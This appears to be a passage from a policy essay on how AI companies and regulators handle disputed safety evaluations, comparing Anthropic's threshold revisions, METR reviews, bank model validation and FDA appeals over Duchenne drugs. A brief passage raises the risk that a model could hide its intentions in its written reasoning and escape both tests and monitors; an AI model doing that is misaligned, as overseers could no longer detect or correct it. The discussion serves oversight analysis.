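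Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. It had found lists of controls for future models too rigid, and it argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI reports another reason, which bears directly on disputes about test results. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

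The GovAI researchers disliked the revision at first, especially the loss of the commitment to pause. They came to see it more favorably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic will judge the strength of its own argument. A company can always find an argument that convinces itself if a release matters enough to it. Mowshowitz would require the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer all to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would also give some technical staff a veto.

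An early test of the new approach gave this objection some support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. The staff survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

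Not all later revisions made the policy more lenient. In April, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews. In May, it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, making it narrower in one respect and broader in another. The threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help an expert-backed team, but now covers only models that can substitute for scarce world-class experts. Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to a weapon. The new threshold is broader in that it includes harm comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one applied only to harm "far beyond" it.

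### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining when AI is speeding up AI research dangerously. It has changed the definition three times in 2026.

| Effective date | When a model, or the company's models together, reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI |
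| February 24, 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2, 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
| July 8, 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must seem likely, not just possible |

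The February change removed the entry-level threshold at an awkward moment, two weeks after Anthropic wrote on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. In Anthropic's defense, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so it had accepted much of the work that a crossing would have required.

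The April revision mostly clarified what "doubling" meant. Readers had been unsure whether it referred to researchers' productivity or to AI progress, and Anthropic specified AI progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision can reverse a verdict. Suppose the fastest sustained pace of AI progress without help from AI was 10 points a year on some scale. Other sources of progress have since slowed, so the pace would now be 6 without AI's help, but is 12 with it. Under the April wording, the company has reached the threshold because 12 / 6 = 2. The July wording also requires 12 / 10 to be at least 2, and it is only 1.2, so the company has not reached the threshold.

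Anthropic wanted this result. It argued that in such a case progress might continue at the same speed, while the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. This reason is coherent, but the next Risk Report covered the company's models up to July 15, and the new wording took effect one week before that date. The report, published in August, found that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include a section on the changes to its thresholds, so readers could at least see that the standard had changed.

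*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. A threshold of 1.95 would have reversed the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

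On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the pace of progress across models can meet the threshold even if no single model does.

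The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. But a critic could reply that the company found it easier to be honest because admitting a crossing now has milder consequences, which also fits the argument about incentives. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development and doing ambitious security research, while the most demanding safeguards are only recommendations for the whole industry.

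Only a few people can verify how the criterion was applied, so the public cannot properly check the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern.

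### How banks check their models

Banks have a similar conflict of interest. They use mathematical models to estimate how much money they could lose, and a lower estimate lets traders take larger positions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on controlling the risks of such models. It asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed.

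Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators, the staff who check models, should generally be independent of the people who build and use them. The guidance called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to more senior managers. Banks were also supposed to give control staff the power to restrict a model's use. An exception that let a bank use a model before full validation had to be temporary and subject to limits.

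In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the size of the risk. They still expect banks to validate their models, but the new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses show how validation can fail even when a bank has a separate team for it. In early 2012, traders in the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office held an enormous position in credit derivatives, bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The bank limited the office's value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that the office should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January the office went over that limit.

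One of the office's own staff was already building a new value-at-risk model. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, approved it at the end of the month. Under the new model, the office's estimated value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put it back under the limit. The traders then added to the position, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

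JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found serious flaws in the new model. Staff ran it partly by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The reviewers had noticed some of the operational problems but approved the model on the condition that the office fix them, which it did not finish doing. The investigators found that pressure from the office may have led the reviewers to hurry and overlook flaws. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and raised its published first-quarter figure for the office from $67 million to $129 million.

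The reviewers had the independence that SR 11-7 recommended, but apparently too little influence to insist on more time. If the bank had kept the old limit in force while running both models side by side for several months, the new model could not have ended the breach. Similarly, an AI company that changes a threshold while a model is under review could keep applying the old threshold to that model unless the board, after hearing from the safety team, decides otherwise.

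AI companies would find it harder than banks to tell whether a new criterion is better. A bank can compare its estimates with actual losses every day. If losses exceed the estimate on 30 of 250 trading days, when about 12 or 13 would be normal, the model is probably wrong. AI companies have no such record for catastrophes and cannot wait to collect one, so they depend more on people who will challenge the criteria. METR has done part of that work at Anthropic, with access to private evidence and no stake in a launch. But METR cannot stop Anthropic from using a threshold, while under SR 11-7 a bank's control staff were supposed to be able to restrict the use of a model. Banks also have supervisors who can punish them when internal checks fail. In 2013 JPMorgan paid US and British regulators about $920 million over the London Whale affair.

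## Recording dissent and protecting those who object

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold for AI research. An employee who loses the same argument inside a company has fewer options, and using them can put their job at risk. Suppose a biology team believes its laboratory trial shows that a model is dangerous, but the company relies on reassuring quiz results and prepares to release the model. The team could try to have its objection included in the report, request a second review, appeal to the board, report a breach of company rules, or go to a regulator.

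### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allow

| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Written objection | Criticism of a draft Risk Report goes to the decision-makers, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No stated right to attach one |
| Second review | The trust can require an outside review, but staff cannot | The Safety Advisory Group can seek an independent opinion, but staff have no stated right to one |
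| Appeal to the board | Only for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct | No stated right |
| Report of a breach | Yes, anonymously or by name | Yes, and staff can also raise concerns about how the company carries out its framework |
| Regulator | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

Anthropic's procedure for written objections is the most useful of these to the biology team, because people who did not write the report read the criticism. Anthropic also gives the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees, so members of the team might be able to check how it describes their trial. But the policy does not require anyone to answer the criticism, and the procedure applies only to the periodic Risk Reports.

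OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, but does not specify whether that record includes a dissenting member's reasons.

A written objection can be valuable even if it changes nothing at the time. If the objectors write down what they expect to go wrong, the company can check later whether they were right. With a log of past objections, OpenAI would have had a better idea of how much weight to give its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update.

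If every team whose result was overruled had a right to a second review, few releases would happen on time. A company could limit that right to objections that identify the disputed claim and describe a result that would settle it.

Contracts can also discourage people from objecting. In May 2024, Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety concerns, and it lets people reveal that such a clause exists.

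### Broken rules and disputed evidence

Both companies have clearer procedures for reporting broken rules than for disputing evidence. At Anthropic, staff can report a possible breach of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. They can take a complaint about the RSO to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to correct confirmed breaches and to protect the person from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unconfirmed ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk.

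An investigator can check such a report against the policy's wording. If Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months and publishes nothing for seven, it has broken its promise. But in the biology team's case, the company ran both tests, considered both results and preferred the quiz. That may have been a serious mistake, yet it is hard to say which rule the company broke, because the policy leaves such choices to judgment. An investigator could conclude in good faith that there was no breach, and the board might then hear of the objection only as an unsubstantiated report.

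Some complaints concern both the company's judgment and the honesty of its report. The team could make such a complaint if it had told the people drafting the report why it was wrong to call the trial inconclusive, and the report called it inconclusive anyway. Anthropic says it intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", but it is harder to prove that a company breached an intention than that it missed a deadline.

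OpenAI's rule is broader because employees can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the safety framework or concerns about its implementation. Such a report could include a complaint that the company relied on the wrong test. However, under the framework, OpenAI promises corrective action only when it confirms a violation.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a similar gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, are insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to raise such concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization, and accepted that companies could protect their trade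 secrets.

### Published second reviews

A second review is better suited to a disagreement about evidence, because the reviewer can assess whether the argument is sound even if nobody broke a rule. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage. Two reviews accompanied it, one by METR and one by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work.

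Anthropic had concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing significantly to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Both reviewers accepted that estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. Anthropic reported that the exercise had led it to substantially revise its threat models, which describe how a model might cause harm. The exercise had also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The published reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which had been available for five months.

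METR's reviews of the 2026 Risk Reports followed a similar pattern. In the second, METR raised the possibility that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic announced in November that it had, though it is unclear whether the review influenced the announcement.

In each case the reviewers accepted the estimate of catastrophic risk but objected to the reasons for it. Anthropic may have been right each time and explained itself badly. But finding a gap in an argument is also much easier than showing that a very small probability is too low. Either way, the reviews could help a dissenting employee. Anyone at Anthropic who had thought the staff survey was weak evidence could now cite METR's published criticism of it.

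Anthropic's current policy asks outside reviewers to explain any disagreement with the report's main claims and to state whether the redacted material is relevant to the disagreement. Such a review is mandatory for heavily redacted reports on a model that crosses the threshold for AI research. In its November announcement, however, Anthropic attributed the crossing to its overall progress and not to any single model, which made it harder to tell when a review is required. Unless the trust requests a review itself, the RSO may have to decide whether any one model meets the condition.

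Outside reviewers also need employees who can explain the evidence to them. At OpenAI, that contact became part of a dispute over three dismissals.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

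The researchers replied on October 8 with a public letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two of the company's advisory groups. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different explanation for each of them.

Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for such an investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Chan reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job.

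Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, Wang later asked the IT department to remove the access, but it did not. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

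All three also deny having leaked information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe shifting norms and procedures the company was still writing. Seeing the policies as they stood at the time would help, but outsiders would also need to know what the researchers had shared. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, made a similar point, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said it mattered what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

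Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The public evidence is not enough to show whether this is true. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about confidentiality, and it could also have been stricter with people whose work was inconvenient. Neither account attributes the dismissals to a dispute over a particular evaluation.

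Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work as they used to. Such fear could affect disputes over safety evaluations. If five employees know a test is flawed and each independently has a 50% chance of objecting, there is a 97% chance that at least one will object (1 − 0.5⁵). If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, this drops to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). For a specialized test that only one person understands, the chance of an objection drops from 50% to 10%. Fear could therefore do the most harm where the fewest people are able to spot a mistake.

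The letter asks OpenAI to:

- keep the public commitment that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's
- avoid developments that make models still harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring
- publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company
- set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

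I find the last request the easiest to support, because granting it would help whichever side is right about the dismissals. A written procedure could specify what an employee may share with an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. It would protect confidential information and give employees who followed it a defense. The letter does not ask for a right to have objections recorded or answered, so the biology team would still have trouble getting a response to its trial.

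### Taking the objection outside

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to 爱范儿, he also led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. In early October he resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic.

Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its safeguards after it finds problems. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He prefers the methods of industries where failures are too harmful to learn from in this way. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and the slow, careful planning of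 nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

In OpenAI's defense, some problems are hard to find before release, but relying on finding them afterwards is a poor plan when a failure could be catastrophic. It is harder to know whether AI companies can build layers that fail independently, as Robinson proposes. If a model learns to hide its intentions in its written reasoning, for example, both the alignment tests and the monitors that read this reasoning may miss the problem. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

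Robinson also thought the problem went beyond particular rules or new laws to the company's culture. That view carries some weight because Robinson had helped write the company's rules. Some online critics responded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Their finances don't make their arguments any better or worse, but employees with less money may be less able to afford to object.

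Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had spent three years in pre-training research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon's posts, which PBS says reached more than 100 million people overnight, warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify before the New York City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin.

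Coxon's warnings are about the direction of the whole industry, though news reports often call Coxon a whistleblower. The warnings contain no claim that Anthropic broke a rule or misread a test, so a channel for reporting breaches would have been of little use.

Other employees have spoken to the press anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

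OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The article is good evidence that some staff are seriously worried, but Mills does not report how many hold each view. The article also does not show that these staff had tried the companies' internal channels without success, because people also talk to journalists to pressure a company while a decision is still open.

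### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe either that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. Under the act, a catastrophic risk involves certain kinds of AI incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

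The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators and journalists are not on the list, so this provision would not have protected a disclosure to METR, though Korbak describes those conversations as ordinary work, not whistleblowing. The provision might not have covered Coxon either, since someone in pre-training research may not be responsible for managing these risks.

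Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

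In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who report actual or suspected breaches on reasonable grounds. If they are treated badly after reporting, the employer generally has to prove that it acted for another reason. The EU's Code of Practice goes further for companies that sign it, describing a healthy risk culture as one in which staff can challenge decisions about serious risks and do not face retaliation for giving authorities well-founded information about them.

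Some disputes about whether a test is valid would qualify under these rules, though none of the rules was written for them. The table uses invented cases to show how I think the rules would apply to an evaluator at a large company. A court could read the rules differently.

| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips a test that its published framework requires | Covered, because SB 53 requires it to follow its framework | Probably covered, if the omission suggests a failure to assess serious risks |
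| The company publicly calls a model low-risk and conceals a credible result that contradicts this | Probably covered, as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Probably covered, for the same reason as above |
| The evaluator has good evidence of a catastrophic danger, but managers disagree | Covered if the belief is reasonable and the danger specific and substantial | Covered if the evaluator also reasonably suspects a breach |
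| The evaluator thinks a reassuring test is weak, but has no evidence that the model is dangerous | Probably not covered | Covered only if the method may fall short of the legal standard |

If its trial is sound, the biology team is in the third position, because it has evidence of danger. A colleague who thinks only that the quiz proves nothing is in the fourth. That colleague may be just as right, and the objection should be enough to change the decision under a framework that requires safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out a danger. But SB 53 would protect the colleague only if they reasonably believed that the danger exists or that the company has broken the law. Doubt about the company's reassurance is not enough, unless the company ignored such a requirement in its own framework.

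European law gives this colleague a somewhat better argument. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so someone could report a badly designed test as a possible breach. But even the best available tests may be weak, and a company that uses them can comply with the law and still be wrong about the model.

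## How medicines and food regulators settle scientific disagreements

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a drug reviewer who thinks a reassuring test proves too little can file a written objection without showing that anyone broke a rule, and a manager has to answer it in writing. An evaluator at an AI company with the same concern may have no rule to cite and no right to an answer.

### How the FDA divides a review

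A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA the data from its trials. Physicians at the agency's drug center assess the clinical results, statisticians check the analysis, and other specialists examine the dose, toxicology, manufacturing and trial sites. Each group writes its own review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the director of the office above the reviewing division usually signs the decision.

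The FDA drug center's *Equal Voice* policy (2010, last revised in August 2025) requires the decision-maker to hear from every relevant discipline but allows them to give some more weight than others. The decision-maker then writes a memo explaining the decision and how they considered any differences of opinion. The center aims for "alignment", which means staff support a decision even if they would have made a different one. Managers are not supposed to seek alignment by pressuring anyone to change their view.

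Staff who can't support a decision have three routes of appeal.

| Route | Who decides | When staff can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the chain of command | The manager one level above the decision-maker, then each higher level up to the center director | When discussion has failed | No fixed limit |
| Direct appeal | The center director, advised by a temporary panel | When the matter is urgent and serious and the director has not yet decided | About 50 business days |
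| Agency appeal | The FDA commissioner, advised by a standing board | Within 10 days of the center's written decision | 90 calendar days |

To appeal to higher management, an employee submits a signed statement of what they disagree with and what should change. Nobody may alter the statement or remove it from the file. The employee can't add new evidence or a new analysis of old data at this stage, because the original decision-maker has to see it first. Whoever decides the appeal should also sign the decision about the drug, so that a manager who overrules a subordinate takes responsibility for the result.

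In a direct appeal, the center's ombuds (an official who helps staff with disputes) and the director first judge whether the matter is serious enough for an advisory panel. If it is, one panel member comes from a list that the dissenting employee can supply.

The FDA (2009) set up a procedure for scientific disputes in all its centers, which individuals, groups and whole offices can use. A board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist checks whether the center followed its own procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and let the objector speak at every level, but it does not rule on who is right about the science. The commissioner can then send the dispute back to the center. Companies can appeal decisions on their own products through a separate process, described in the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2019).

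None of the staff procedures guarantees publication, but since 2007 federal law has required the FDA to publish its main review documents when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient. These documents must summarize any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them.

### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. Affected boys' muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting, and most can no longer walk by early adolescence. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is designed to make muscle cells skip part of the faulty gene and produce a shortened dystrophin that partly works. It could suit about 13% of patients.

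The FDA had to decide whether eteplirsen qualified for accelerated approval. This pathway lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must run further studies to confirm that benefit.

Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist, and the papers the agency published with it. The main trial had 12 boys. Eight took one of two doses and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug. The drug did not improve how far they could walk in six minutes. After about three and a half years, the reviewers could not distinguish their decline from that of untreated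 boys in other studies.

Sarepta measured dystrophin in two ways. In the first, some dystrophin was detected in 17.4% of muscle fibers after 180 weeks, compared with 1.1% in untreated samples. In the second, the average amount of dystrophin was only 0.93% of normal. Both figures could be right, because a fiber with a trace of the protein counts as much as a healthy one in the first measure. But the apparent rise in that measure was hard to trust, because an earlier version of it had given 13% before treatment and few of the boys had usable samples from before treatment.

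The FDA therefore asked for samples from a second study. Twelve patients had usable measurements from before treatment and after 48 weeks. Their dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount, depending on the calculation method. The rise was statistically significant, but only one patient gained more than one percentage point.

Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, and Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug center, accepted these figures. They agreed that dystrophin was the right protein to measure but disagreed about whether such a small increase was likely to help anyone.

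Unger noted that experts had proposed about 10% of normal as the minimum for a measurable benefit. He compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under ten inches of snow. He argued that if this effect was enough, it was hard to see what statistically significant effect would be too small.

Woodcock found no evidence for a 10% threshold, partly because older laboratory methods had overestimated low levels of dystrophin. She thought differences below 10% probably mattered, and that even a six-month delay in losing the ability to walk would be valuable. She also found that boys with more dystrophin had declined less on a scale of everyday movements.

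That last argument rests on very little data. Woodcock's memo lists nine boys who could still walk and had a usable measurement. The correlation between their dystrophin levels and change in score is about 0.8, but it falls to about 0.6 without the boy who did best. For the six-minute walk it is about 0.5. Woodcock left out two boys who could no longer walk, one of whom had the third-highest dystrophin level in the trial. In her defense, both had stopped walking early on, perhaps too soon for the drug to help.

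Woodcock and Unger also weighed the possible mistakes differently. Woodcock told the FDA's outside advisers that regulators rarely consider the harm of rejecting a drug that works, and that patients bear most of that harm. Unger worried about false hope, infections from the tubes used for weekly infusions, and patients becoming unwilling to join trials of better drugs. The advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

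### The appeal and the commissioner's ruling

Woodcock told the review board that she had leaned towards approval as early as 2014. On May 4, 2016, she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug. She had not yet seen even drafts of their final reviews. When she circulated her own reasoning in July, some of it was new to the team, but almost nobody challenged it. One reviewer who knew the research on dystrophin well kept quiet because the decision seemed settled. Borio accepted that Woodcock meant well, but the board feared that her early involvement had discouraged scientific debate.

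Unger appealed on July 18. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip the temporary panel because it would have advised Woodcock, who had already decided. Three weeks later the board found that Unger had had an adequate chance to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence. It did not recommend sending the dispute back.

The board pointed out that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific objection and she had decided it in her own favor. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or to convene a panel of experts. Borio added that, in her personal assessment, the data did not support approval.

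On September 16, Califf chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority", as Lincoln Daily News reported. He found no undue influence on her from patients or other outside pressure, but warned that the program's serious shortcomings should not set a broad precedent. He said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He later explained that he didn't think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19.

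Califf's reason is generally sound, because drug approvals would be less trustworthy if politicians made them. But Unger's objection never got an independent ruling, because the board could assess only the process and Califf declined to decide the science. The FDA's procedure works best when the center director can judge a dispute between other people, but here the director was a party to the dispute.

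The warning about precedent had limited effect. In 2019 the FDA approved golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug, on the same surrogate endpoint. Unger's office had opposed it, but a more senior official granted Sarepta's appeal while criticizing the company's delay in running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. In November 2025 a trial of golodirsen and casimersen, a related drug, missed its main goal. Basile (2023) reported in *FDA's approval of Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug under scrutiny* that eteplirsen's trial was still unfinished in August 2023, seven years after the drug's approval.

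### Elevidys

Sarepta's next dispute over Duchenne was about Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy, and it went to a different part of the FDA, the center for biological products. Elevidys carries instructions for making microdystrophin, a much shorter version of dystrophin. In an early trial with 41 boys, the treated group did not do significantly better overall than the placebo group on a scale of everyday movements, although the four- and five-year-olds seemed to benefit.

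The treatment clearly led muscles to produce microdystrophin, but the FDA's reviewers doubted that this predicted a benefit. Microdystrophin does not occur naturally, so they could not compare the symptoms of people born with different amounts of it.

In May 2023, outside advisers to the FDA narrowly favored accelerated approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, but the agency's own reviewers opposed it. An opinion article from Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy, *Should FDA Grant Accelerated Approval to Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy?* (2023), supported the reviewers' position. In June, Peter Marks, director of the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, overruled the reviewers and approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds who could walk.

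A larger trial, which reported its results that October, randomly assigned 125 boys aged four to seven to Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on the 34-point movement scale and the placebo group 1.9, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). The treated boys did somewhat better on secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up from the floor. Researchers usually treat such results as a reason for another trial, because when a study has many measures, a few may look good by luck.

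Marks found them persuasive. In June 2024 he overruled the reviewers again, as well as two senior managers. He gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. David Rind, of a nonprofit that assesses drug prices, had argued that authorizing therapies after they fail their efficacy endpoints casts doubt on the whole accelerated pathway, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Accelerated Approval of Sarepta DMD Gene Therapy Comes Under Fire*.

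In March 2025 Sarepta disclosed that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June it reported a second such death. Neither patient could walk, and the company stopped supplying the drug to patients who couldn't. In July the FDA asked it to halt all shipments. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed, and a week later resumed supplying patients who could walk. Also in July, the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against approving the drug in the EU. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who couldn't walk and added its most prominent type of warning, about liver injury.

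In January 2026 Sarepta reported that boys treated with Elevidys in the large trial had declined more slowly over three years than an outside comparison group. A randomized comparison was no longer possible because the original placebo group had received the drug after the first year. Outside comparisons are risky in Duchenne because boys of the same age vary so much in how well they move, as FDA data reproduced by Public Citizen show. By September 2026 the FDA was demanding proof that microdystrophin predicts a clinical benefit, according to the opinion column *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne* (Lee, 2026).

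### Who was right

The reviewers' case looks strongest for patients who could not walk. Marks extended the approval of Elevidys to them without a randomized trial showing a benefit, two of them died of liver failure, and the FDA reversed the decision after 17 months. But the reviewers had mainly objected to the lack of evidence of benefit, and the deaths do not show that the drug is ineffective. The FDA also had a new center director by then, Vinay Prasad, who had criticized the approvals before joining the agency, so the reversal reflected a change of personnel as well as new evidence.

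For boys who can walk, the main trial supports the reviewers' doubts about Elevidys but doesn't show that the drug is useless. Eteplirsen is even harder to judge. *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, October 2026) profiled a long-term patient who has done unusually well. Some patients would do better than average without any drug, so his outcome may not be due to eteplirsen.

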